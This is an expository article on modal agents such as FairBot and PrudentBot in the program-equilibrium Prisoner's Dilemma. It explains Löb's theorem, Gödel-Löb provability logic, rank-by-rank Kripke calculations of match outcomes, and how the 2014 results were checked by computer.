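# Verifying modal agents and Löbian cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

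## What are modal agents, and what is claimed about them?

Modal agents are idealised computer programs that read each other's source code and choose their move in a game by what they can prove about each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues introduced them in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They claimed that two such programs can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without being copies of each other and without being exploitable by a hostile opponent. The proof takes two lines using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, though most people at first guess that the programs can't cooperate. Two of the 2014 authors wrote a program that recomputed their results. Versions of the theory in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, date from 2026. Judging what either check covers requires understanding the game, the logic and the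 exact wording of the claims.

### A game between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without consulting, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's number first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
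| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The same dilemma arises with any payoffs for which exploiting a cooperator is best, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating with a defector.

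In the program version of the game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D, and the players collect the resulting payoffs. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) write the outcome in code as the pair agent1(agent2.source), agent2(agent1.source). A program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by submitting a different program against the other's. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium, but they are no longer the only one.

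The oldest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, well before Tennenholtz. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

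As Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*, CliqueBot requires byte-for-byte identity and rejects a program that does exactly the same thing with different formatting. Adding a comment to one of two copies makes both defect. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but then the programmer has to do all the reasoning about who deserves cooperation beforehand. The program could also run the opponent's code and copy the result, but two programs of that sort call each other without end unless some random element breaks the loop. Barasz and colleagues instead let the program look for a proof of what the opponent will do.

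### Arithmetic about proofs

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. PA's language refers only to numbers, so statements about proofs and programs have to be encoded as statements about numbers. Kurt Gödel's 1931 method assigns a code number to every sentence and every proof. "The text p is a correct proof of the sentence φ" then becomes a relation between two numbers that PA can express. PA can therefore also express "some number codes a proof of φ", which is the provability predicate, usually written □φ. Programs have code numbers too, so PA can express that a given program returns C on a given input.

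Two notations look alike here and must stay apart. PA ⊢ φ is a statement about PA, made from outside: a proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA can use as a line in its own proofs. Löb isolated three facts that connect them, the derivability conditions:

- Necessitation: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. A proof is a finite object, and PA can verify any particular one.
- Distribution: PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of an implication and a proof of its first half, one can join them into a proof of the second half, and PA can prove this.
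- Inner necessitation: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the first condition again, except that PA itself now proves it.

PA cannot prove every instance of a fourth principle, □φ → φ (what is provable is true). Every instance is nevertheless true, assuming that PA proves only truths. When φ is a contradiction, ⊥, the instance □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this if it is consistent. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* traces the failure to the words "some number" in the definition of □φ, "some number encodes a proof of φ". PA's axioms also hold in structures with extra, infinitely large "numbers", and one of these can count as the code of a proof with infinitely many steps. PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥ is called PA+1.

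The last tool is the diagonal lemma. For any property of numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to "the code number of B has this property". This lets sentences and agents refer to themselves.

### The agents

Barasz and colleagues treat an agent as a formula of PA with one free variable. Put the code number of agent Y in for the variable of agent X, and the result is a sentence, [X(Y) = C]. If it is true, X cooperates with Y; if it is false, X defects. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone and DefectBot with no one. FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it:

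[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

FairBot's name appears on both sides of its definition, which the diagonal lemma permits. This FairBot cannot be implemented, because no program can decide in general whether a proof of a given sentence exists. DupocBot(k), a version that searches only for proofs up to some length k, can be implemented, but its theory is harder.

FairBot has one shortcoming from a player's point of view. It cooperates with CooperateBot and takes 3 where 4 was there for the asking. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the 2014 authors, argued when he announced the paper that this is a serious fault: any natural process that does not predict one's actions is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and an agent has no reason to pay a rock for its good behaviour. PrudentBot repairs the fault with a second test. It cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with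 it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot:

[PrudentBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D])

The second box expresses provability in PA+1, because proving a statement from an extra axiom is equivalent to proving that the axiom implies the statement.

FairBot's match against DefectBot shows why PrudentBot needs the stronger system. PA proves that DefectBot never cooperates, so a PA proof that it does cooperate would make PA inconsistent. PA can verify this, so it proves that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥. Since PA is consistent, FairBot defects. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, but PA+1 can. Oesterheld generalizes the point. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every proof search would succeed and every agent of this type would cooperate. Proving that one of them ever defects therefore requires assuming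 that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot ran both its tests in PA, it could not cooperate even with a copy of itself.

Modal agents are defined by a pattern that FairBot and PrudentBot share. An agent is modal if there is a fixed formula such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves the agent's choice equivalent to that formula applied to the sentences "Z cooperates with this agent" and "Z cooperates with Y", where Y runs over a finite list of simpler modal agents. Each of these sentences must stand inside a box, so a modal agent acts only on what is provable about its opponent's moves. CooperateBot and DefectBot qualify trivially. CliqueBot does not, because it treats two opponents with the same behaviour differently when their texts differ.

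### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence B that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ B ↔ □B. Gödel had already shown that the sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is true but not provable. Three years after Henkin's question, Löb answered it with a more general result. If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. This means PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ.

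The argument below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, but is split into smaller steps so that each uses only one rule or fact. The hypothesis is PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ with this property.
2. PA ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). Necessitation, applied to the left-to-right half of step 1.
3. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). Distribution, applied to step 2.
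4. PA ⊢ □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ). Distribution again.
5. PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. Inner necessitation.
6. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ. Propositional logic, from steps 3, 4 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ. Step 6 and the hypothesis.
8. PA ⊢ ψ. Step 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1.
9. PA ⊢ □ψ. Necessitation, applied to step 8.
10. PA ⊢ φ. Steps 7 and 9.

The proof uses the hypothesis only once, at step 7. The other steps use only the diagonal lemma and the three conditions, so the theorem holds for any predicate that satisfies them, as Arbital's *Löb's theorem* notes. Setting φ = ⊥ gives Gödel's second theorem. The length each step adds doesn't matter when proofs can be arbitrarily long. Under a length limit, the proof must account for that added length, and inner necessitation is the hardest step to justify.

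### FairBot against FairBot

Let φ be the sentence [FairBot(FairBot) = C]. FairBot's definition, with FairBot as the opponent, gives PA ⊢ φ ↔ □φ, so φ is a Henkin sentence. The right-to-left half of this equivalence, □φ → φ, is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so PA ⊢ φ. A proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot therefore exists, and both players find it and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, and LaVictoire traces the algorithm to a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong.

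This version of the proof relies on both players being the same formula. Barasz and colleagues give a second version for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The definitions give □A → B and □B → A, hence (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). A proof of A ∧ B can be extended to a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and A ∧ B follows by Löb's theorem. (Barasz and colleagues call □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) a tautology. Strictly, it needs necessitation and distribution, and a proof assistant would not accept it without them.) The argument doesn't compare the players' source code, so it still holds if they are written in different programming languages. Within limits, it also holds if they use different formal systems. For example, a FairBot that searches for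 proofs in PA plus "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that searches in PA+1.

Across several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what FairBot with limited search would do against a copy of itself. Around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. The usual reasoning is that the first FairBot must prove that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and that no finite proof can contain the whole chain.

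FairBot requires only that a proof of cooperation exist, and a proof about a program need not follow the program's run, just as one can prove that a sorting routine always halts without sorting every list. The proof that two FairBots cooperate therefore need not replay their searches. The ten-step proof avoids an endless nesting of proofs by using a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability through its code number. ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, the FairBots cooperate". Steps 2 to 6 show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of cooperation, without using any facts about FairBot. FairBot's source code matters only at step 7, which uses it to derive actual cooperation from provable cooperation.

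If two copies of FairBot both defected and no proof of cooperation existed, each would be following its rule, but Löb's theorem does not show that they defect. For that, PA would have to prove "if it is provable that FairBot defects against itself, then it does". A proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Cooperation and defection therefore differ because FairBot searches for a proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues confirm this with the mirror image of DupocBot. This agent cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. With a large enough limit on proof length, it defects against itself by the same theorem, even though its rule sounds more generous.

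### The claims

For single matches, the results of Barasz and colleagues come to this. PA+2 is PA+1 with the further axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

| Match | Outcome | System that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot v. CooperateBot | both cooperate | PA |
| FairBot v. DefectBot | both defect | PA+1 |
| FairBot v. FairBot | both cooperate | PA |
| PrudentBot v. CooperateBot | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates | PA+2 |
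| PrudentBot v. DefectBot | both defect | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot v. FairBot | both cooperate | PA |
| PrudentBot v. PrudentBot | both cooperate | PA |

PrudentBot's two cooperative matches, against FairBot and against itself, reduce to FairBot's. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that PA+1 proves it. FairBot therefore passes PrudentBot's second test, leaving only the condition □[FairBot(PrudentBot) = C], and the earlier argument about A and B applies. PrudentBot also passes its own second test, because PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the test, which would require a proof in PA+1 that CooperateBot defects. A finite calculation can settle any one such match without a search through proofs.

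Other claims cover infinitely many agents, so no number of matches can establish them. The most important is that FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable, meaning that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them. FairBot cooperates with an agent X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and what PA proves is true, so X does cooperate. This argument holds for any X, modal or not, but it relies on the soundness of PA, which PA cannot prove, so a verification has to reason about PA from outside. Because no opponent can get 4 by defecting against FairBot, a player who faces FairBot can do no better than 3, and a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

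Barasz and colleagues also claim that any two modal agents have a well-defined outcome, which depends only on their modal formulas, and that modal agents respond only to what their opponents do. They further claim that a modal agent which consults no third party, as PrudentBot consults DefectBot, cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Such an agent X applies its formula to a single sentence, "the opponent cooperates with X". For CooperateBot that sentence is provably true. For FairBot it is equivalent to □[X(FairBot) = C], which is also provably true if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. The formula's inputs are then equivalent in both cases, so X cooperates with CooperateBot too. At least one other claim has less published support. It states that every modal agent which defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slower members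 of a certain family of FairBot-like agents. Barasz and colleagues printed only a sketch of the argument, in a footnote, because the full proof had grown too long.

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Mechanizing a theory means writing it in such a language. A person, a search procedure or a language model may find the steps, but a small component called the kernel checks the finished proof, so trust in the proof rests on the kernel. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) had language models write most of their code for the proof assistant Lean. They argue that a proof's origin does not affect its validity once the kernel has accepted it. A Lean file can still rely on unproved assumptions, either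 by adding its own axioms or by marking a gap with the word "sorry", which lets an unproved statement through with a warning. Duclaux and colleagues report no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

The kernel checks that a proof is correct, but not that a definition captures what its author meant. If someone mistakenly defined □ to be false of every sentence, FairBot would never cooperate, and the kernel would still accept a correct proof that FairBot is unexploitable.

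## How can a finite calculation decide what two modal agents do?

A computer can decide a match between two modal agents by filling in a table of truth values, usually with three or four rows. This works because the agents' formulas only combine a few sentences about who cooperates, using "and", "or", "not" and boxes. They don't refer to numbers, proof lengths or the wording of source code. Gödel-Löb logic (GL) is a small logic for formulas of this kind, and a computer can always decide whether GL proves a given one. Searching through PA's proofs is a worse method because it only settles the question if it finds a proof of [X(Y) = C]. However long the search runs without finding one, a longer proof may still exist.

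### The logic GL

A formula of GL consists of variables (p, q, r and so on), ⊤ for "true", ⊥ for "false", the usual connectives and □. The axioms are all propositional tautologies and every instance of two schemes:

- Distribution: □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Löb's axiom: □(□A → A) → □A.

GL has two inference rules. B follows from A and A → B, and if A is a theorem, so is □A. Löb's axiom is Löb's theorem with provability written as □, and Löb showed that PA proves every instance of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom first appeared in modal notation in a 1963 paper by Smiley that dealt with the logical basis of ethics and didn't consider arithmetic.

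Inner necessitation, □A → □□A, is missing from the list because it follows from the rest. A implies □(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A), since □(A ∧ □A) yields □A. Boxing both sides gives □A → □(□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)). Löb's axiom, applied to A ∧ □A, then gives □A → □(A ∧ □A), which implies □A → □□A.

If GL proves a formula, then replacing its variables with any sentences of arithmetic and reading □ as "PA proves" gives a theorem of PA. This fact is called the arithmetical soundness of GL, and Barasz and colleagues take it from a 1996 introduction by Per Lindström. It lets them reason in GL and draw conclusions about agents that are formulas of PA.

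### Worlds and what they see

We can use Kripke models to decide modal logic, as we use truth tables to decide propositional logic. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* introduces them with this comparison. A Kripke frame is a non-empty set of "worlds" together with a relation that specifies which worlds each world "sees". A model adds a truth value for every variable at every world. Within each world, the connectives work as they do in a truth table. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world it sees.

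A world with no accessible worlds therefore makes every boxed formula true, including □⊥. You can think of it as a world where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA cannot rule out such a world because it cannot prove its own consistency.

GL requires frames in which Löb's axiom holds at every world, whatever values the variables take. These are exactly the frames whose relation is transitive (if w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u) and has no infinite ascending chain, meaning an endless sequence of worlds in which each sees the next. No world in such a frame sees itself, because repeating that world would give an infinite chain.

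To see that the conditions suffice, suppose □A is false at w. Then w sees some world where A is false. If that world sees another where A is false, we move there and repeat the step. Because there is no infinite chain, we must stop at a world v where A is false but A is true at every world v sees. So □A is true at v, and □A → A is false there. By transitivity w sees v, so □(□A → A) is false at w, and the axiom holds there.

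Both conditions are also necessary. Given an infinite ascending chain, let p be false on the chain and true everywhere else. Every world on the chain sees another where p is false, so □p is false there, and □p → p is true at every world in the frame. At the start of the chain, then, □(□p → p) is true but □p is false, so Löb's axiom fails. If instead w sees v and v sees u but w does not see u, making p false only at v and u breaks the axiom at w in the same way. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) checked this correspondence with a proof assistant in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*.

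In 1971 Segerberg proved that GL is complete for a much smaller class of frames, the finite transitive trees in which no world is accessible from itself. Any formula that is not a theorem of GL is therefore false at some world in one of these trees.

For letterless sentences, we can simplify the trees further. A world has rank 0 if it sees nothing, and otherwise its rank is one higher than the highest rank it sees. A world of rank n sees a world of rank n − 1, which sees one of rank n − 2, and so on, so by transitivity it sees worlds of every lower rank. A letterless sentence has no variables that could differ between worlds of the same rank, so it has the same truth value at all of them. We therefore need only one world per rank, which gives a chain 0, 1, 2, …, where each world sees exactly the worlds of lower rank and □φ is true at rank n when φ is true at every rank below n.

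### Turning a match into equations

Let p be "the first agent cooperates with the second" and q "the second cooperates with the first". For two FairBots the definitions give

p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p.

These look circular, and without the boxes the circularity would be a problem: p ↔ q with q ↔ p has two solutions, and p ↔ q with q ↔ ¬p has none. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had studied strategies that respond directly to each other's output. Barasz and colleagues object that in many interesting cases such strategies have several solutions or none, so the approach doesn't yield an algorithm.

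The boxes remove the trouble. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem for GL in 1975, and Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, ranks it as the most striking application of modal logic to provability. Logicians call a formula A(p) modalized in p if every occurrence of p stands inside a box. For any such formula there is a formula H, in which p does not occur, with

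GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H).

H is also unique, in that GL proves any two solutions equivalent. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* extends the theorem to several equations. The method is to solve the first equation for its variable, substitute the solution into the others, and repeat until no variables are left. The equations for a match contain no variables except the ones they define, so the solutions are letterless sentences.

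Simple cases can be solved by hand. The Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, p ↔ ¬□p. Replacing □p with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, or ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for p in ¬□p gives the solution, ¬□⊥, so the Gödel sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. For two FairBots, substituting one equation into the other gives p ↔ □□p. Replacing □□p with ⊤ gives ⊤, and substituting ⊤ for p in □□p gives □□⊤. GL proves this equivalent to ⊤, so both FairBots cooperate.

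Barasz and colleagues show that the uniqueness of the solution also holds in arithmetic. If PA proves that some sentences of arithmetic satisfy the equations, then PA proves each of them equivalent to the letterless solution. The sentence [X(Y) = C] satisfies its equations by the definition of a modal agent, however the agent's code is written, so the outcome depends only on the two modal formulas. They also show that an agent whose formula refers to what is provable about its own move is still a modal agent, because the fixed-point theorem can eliminate the self-reference.

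PrudentBot consults a third party by checking how its opponent plays against DefectBot. A match involving PrudentBot therefore needs an extra variable and an extra equation for that game. An agent may consult only third parties simpler than itself, so the number of extra equations is finite.

### Computing from rank 0 upward

Solving the equations symbolically becomes awkward once several boxes are nested. The chain offers a mechanical route:

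1. Write an equation for the match and for every third-party match on which it depends.
2. At rank 0, mark every boxed formula true.
3. Work out the variables at that rank from the equations. This takes only truth tables, because the values of all the boxed formulas are already in place.
4. At the next rank, mark □φ true if both □φ and φ were true at the previous rank, and false otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until two successive ranks agree on every boxed formula. The values of p and q at that point are the agents' moves.

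Step 4 is the truth condition for the box, rewritten so that each row needs only the row before it. Step 5 reads off the persistent value because □⊥, □□⊥ and the rest of that series are all false in arithmetic, just as each of them is false at every high enough rank. (The theorem that makes this connection exact is one that a program for the calculation must take on trust.)

The procedure always stops. Every boxed formula is true at rank 0. If □φ is false at some rank, then φ was false at a lower rank. That lower rank is also below every later rank, so □φ stays false. Each boxed formula can therefore change only once, from true to false. By steps 3 and 4, the values of the boxed formulas at one rank determine their values at the next, so if none changes from one rank to the next, none will change later. Until then, at least one must become false at each new rank. With N different boxed formulas,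 this can happen at most N times, so all values are constant from rank N onward.

*Modal Combat for arbitrary games*, a forum post that extends modal agents to other games, shows that a modal agent's behaviour eventually becomes constant whatever its opponent does at each rank, because a box changes only once. This doesn't limit how many ranks that takes, since an opponent from outside the modal class could behave the same way for a million ranks and then switch. When both players are modal agents, the limit is N ranks because both players' moves depend on the same finite set of boxed formulas.

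A formula with n boxes differs from its final value at no more than n ranks, not at fewer than n, as Arbital's lemma states. Arbital's own table shows that the Gödel sentence, which has one box, is false at rank 0 and true from rank 1 on, so it differs from its final value at one rank.

### FairBot's matches

In the tables that follow, T stands for true and F for false. Two FairBots play p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p:

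| Rank | □p | □q | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | T | T | T | T |

Both players cooperate at every rank. At rank 0 every proof search succeeds trivially, so both players cooperate there. The searches at rank 1 depend only on rank 0, so they succeed too, and the boxed values repeat immediately. The same holds at every higher rank. This rules out mutual defection, which would require p and q to be false from some rank on. The calculation doesn't go through the ten-step proof of Löb's theorem explicitly, because the frame plays the same role by ending every descending chain at rank 0. If the chain could descend forever, nothing would force p and q to be true.

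DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot's match against it has the equations p ↔ □q and q ↔ ⊥:

| Rank | □q | p (FairBot) | q (DefectBot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | F |
| 1 | F | F | F |
| 2 | F | F | F |

FairBot's move is true at rank 0 and false at every later rank, so FairBot defects, although checking rank 0 alone would have indicated cooperation. The solution is p ↔ □⊥, which PA also proves.

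A contrary opponent shows that the bound on the number of ranks can be exact. Let the second agent cooperate unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, so that q ↔ ¬□p, and let FairBot keep its equation p ↔ □q:

| Rank | □p | □q | p (FairBot) | q (contrary agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | F |
| 1 | T | F | F | F |
| 2 | F | F | F | T |
| 3 | F | F | F | T |

The equations contain two boxed formulas, and the values do not settle until rank 2. FairBot defects and the contrary agent cooperates, so FairBot gets 4 points. The unboxed version of these equations had no solution.

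### PrudentBot's matches

For PrudentBot against FairBot, let p be PrudentBot's move, q FairBot's move, and r FairBot's move against DefectBot. The equations are

p ↔ □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r), q ↔ □p, r ↔ □⊥.

The last of them comes from the DefectBot table above. S denotes ¬□⊥ → ¬r, the statement that PrudentBot tries to prove in its second test.

| Rank | □⊥ | r | S | □S | □q | p (PrudentBot) | q (FairBot) |
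|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | F | F | T | T | T | T | T |
| 2 | F | F | T | T | T | T | T |

S is true at every rank. At rank 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so the implication holds even though FairBot cooperates with DefectBot there. From rank 1 on, ¬□⊥ is true and FairBot defects against DefectBot, so the implication still holds. The second test therefore always succeeds. This leaves p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p, the same equations as for two FairBots, so both players cooperate.

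When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, a single variable p covers both moves. The extra variable is now PrudentBot's move against DefectBot, for which the definition gives □⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊤). The second conjunct is always true, so this move is again equivalent to □⊥. Call it s. The match has the equations

p ↔ □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬s), s ↔ □⊥.

| Rank | □⊥ | s | ¬□⊥ → ¬s | □(¬□⊥ → ¬s) | □p | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
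| 0 | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | F | F | T | T | T | T |
| 2 | F | F | T | T | T | T |

PrudentBot cooperates with itself. The column for s also settles its match with DefectBot, where both defect.

CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot and with DefectBot alike, so ⊤ takes the place of both of its moves. PrudentBot's equation becomes p ↔ □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤). The formula in the second box simplifies to □⊥, since an implication with a false conclusion is true only when its premise is false:

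| Rank | □⊤ | □⊥ | □□⊥ (second test) | p (PrudentBot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | T | F | T | T |
| 2 | T | F | F | F |
| 3 | T | F | F | F |

PrudentBot defects from rank 2 onward. A program that stopped as soon as p repeated a value would stop at rank 1 and wrongly report cooperation. Step 5 avoids this error by comparing the boxed formulas instead of the moves. The value of □⊥ changes between ranks 0 and 1, so the program continues to rank 2, where that change affects p.

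### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

Suppose PrudentBot ran its second test in PA. The box □(¬□⊥ → ¬r) becomes □¬r, and the match against FairBot has the equations

p ↔ □q ∧ □¬r, q ↔ □p, r ↔ □⊥.

| Rank | r | ¬r | □¬r | □q | p (weakened PrudentBot) | q (FairBot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | F | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | F | T | F | T | F | T |
| 2 | F | T | F | T | F | F |
| 3 | F | T | F | F | F | F |
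| 4 | F | T | F | F | F | F |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at rank 0. Every higher rank sees rank 0, so the second test fails and the weakened PrudentBot defects from rank 1 on. From rank 2 on, FairBot can no longer prove that its opponent cooperates, so it defects too.

In the original agent, the premise ¬□⊥, which is the axiom that PA+1 adds to PA, is false at rank 0 and true everywhere else. The test therefore ignores rank 0, the one world where FairBot's behaviour against DefectBot is misleading. The weakened agent fails to cooperate with itself for the same reason. Its move against DefectBot is still □⊥, so its equation is p ↔ □p ∧ □¬□⊥, which is true at rank 0 and false from rank 1.

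In the discussion below *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author proposes a different PrudentBot and then finds that it seems to fail against FairBot. Assuming consistency at the world where we evaluate the match doesn't help, because the test concerns the worlds visible from there. The assumption has to hold at those worlds, so it must go inside the box.

Barasz and colleagues remark that a system stronger than PA+1 would also work, and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe. One example is a FairBot that searches for its proofs in PA+1. Against DefectBot its move is □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥ and so true at ranks 0 and 1. PrudentBot's second test ignores only rank 0, so the cooperation at rank 1 makes it fail, and both players end up defecting. If PrudentBot ran the second test in PA+2, the premise would be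 ¬□□⊥, and the test would ignore rank 1 as well. The test would then succeed, and the two would cooperate at every rank. PrudentBot would remain unexploitable because its first test would be unchanged.

### Agreement with the 2014 results

In each of the six matches below, the first agent's move is equivalent to one of three letterless sentences, ⊤, □⊥ or □□⊥. The tables agree with the results of Barasz and colleagues on the moves, and also on which system proves each move:

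| Match | First agent cooperates if and only if | Value at ranks 0, 1, 2, … | Move | System in Barasz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot v. FairBot | ⊤ | T, T, T, … | C | PA |
| FairBot v. DefectBot | □⊥ | T, F, F, … | D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot v. FairBot | ⊤ | T, T, T, … | C | PA |
| PrudentBot v. PrudentBot | ⊤ | T, T, T, … | C | PA |
| PrudentBot v. DefectBot | □⊥ | T, F, F, … | D | PA+1 |
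| PrudentBot v. CooperateBot | □□⊥ | T, T, F, … | D | PA+2 |

The agreement in the last column follows from a correspondence between ranks and the systems PA+n. The formula □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front, is true at the ranks below n and false from rank n on. Adding the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ to PA gives a system with the same theorems as PA+n. If an agent defects from rank n on, then "if ¬□ⁿ⊥, the agent defects" is true at every rank. GL therefore proves this conditional, so PA proves it too, and PA+n proves that the agent defects.

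Barasz and colleagues call it "likewise clear" that PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, but they give no steps. The table supplies the steps and shows that no weaker system in the series is enough. PrudentBot's defection is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which states that PA+1 is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency.

*Modal combat*, an introductory article on LessWrong, arrives at the same results for FairBot by solving for fixed points symbolically, without a chain.

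LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the theory, that for any two of the agents they define, some system PA+n decides what the agents do. The termination argument shows that the same holds for every pair of modal agents, and that n need never exceed the number of boxed formulas in the equations. It does not hold for agents in general. Barasz and colleagues point out that one can write an agent that cooperates exactly when all the systems PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on are consistent taken together. No PA+n decides this agent's move, and the agent is not modal because no finite formula built from boxes expresses its condition.

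### What the calculation costs

Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Many complexity theorists believe that some of these problems take more than polynomial time. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that formulas with a single variable are already this hard, while letterless sentences, which have no variables, need only polynomial time. Bou (2020), in *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard*, reports the same gap for GL, and shows that the letterless part of IL, a richer relative of GL that can compare the strength of theories, is still PSPACE-hard.

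Deciding a match takes little computation. The equations contain variables, but each variable has an equation that fixes its value at every rank, so the program never has to try alternative assignments. It also doesn't have to write out the letterless solution, which might be long. With N boxed formulas, ranks 0 to N are always enough. Each entry needs one step of propositional logic or one look at the previous row, so the work is at most proportional to N + 1 times the total length of the equations. PrudentBot against FairBot has four boxed formulas (□⊥, □p, □q and □S), so five rows are enough, and the values had settled by the second.

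Consulting third parties adds equations, but the total is at most m², where m counts the two agents and everyone they consult, directly or indirectly. Each ordered pair of a player and an opponent needs only one equation, and a program can store each solution and reuse it. The 2014 Haskell program automates this kind of calculation, and Critch and colleagues describe it as fast enough for tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

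## What did the 2014 computer check leave to proofs on paper?

The 2014 paper mentions the computer check in one sentence. Barasz and colleagues write that two of them had checked the paper's results with a program, which they put on GitHub. *A primer on provability logic*, a forum post on the mathematics behind the paper, says more narrowly and more accurately that the group used the program to verify the paper's examples. The program takes two agents and works out whether each cooperates with the other. It can confirm that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, but it can't take a statement about all modal agents as input.

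Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote the program in Haskell. It takes two modal agents, given as formulas. LaVictoire said when he announced the paper that they have to be "reasonably simple". Neither version of the paper lists the matches the authors ran, but its examples are the matches of FairBot and PrudentBot with each other, with themselves, and with CooperateBot and DefectBot.

The program also helped the authors find PrudentBot. LaVictoire had earlier described an agent called Masquerade, which did almost everything they wanted but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. He recalls that they found nothing better until they had the program.

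An exchange below LaVictoire's announcement shows how much such a tool can check. A reader asked whether two PrudentBots cooperate if they use theories of different strength. LaVictoire said they do, and that the group had checked this both formally and with the program. He then corrected himself, because the answer was more complicated than he remembered.

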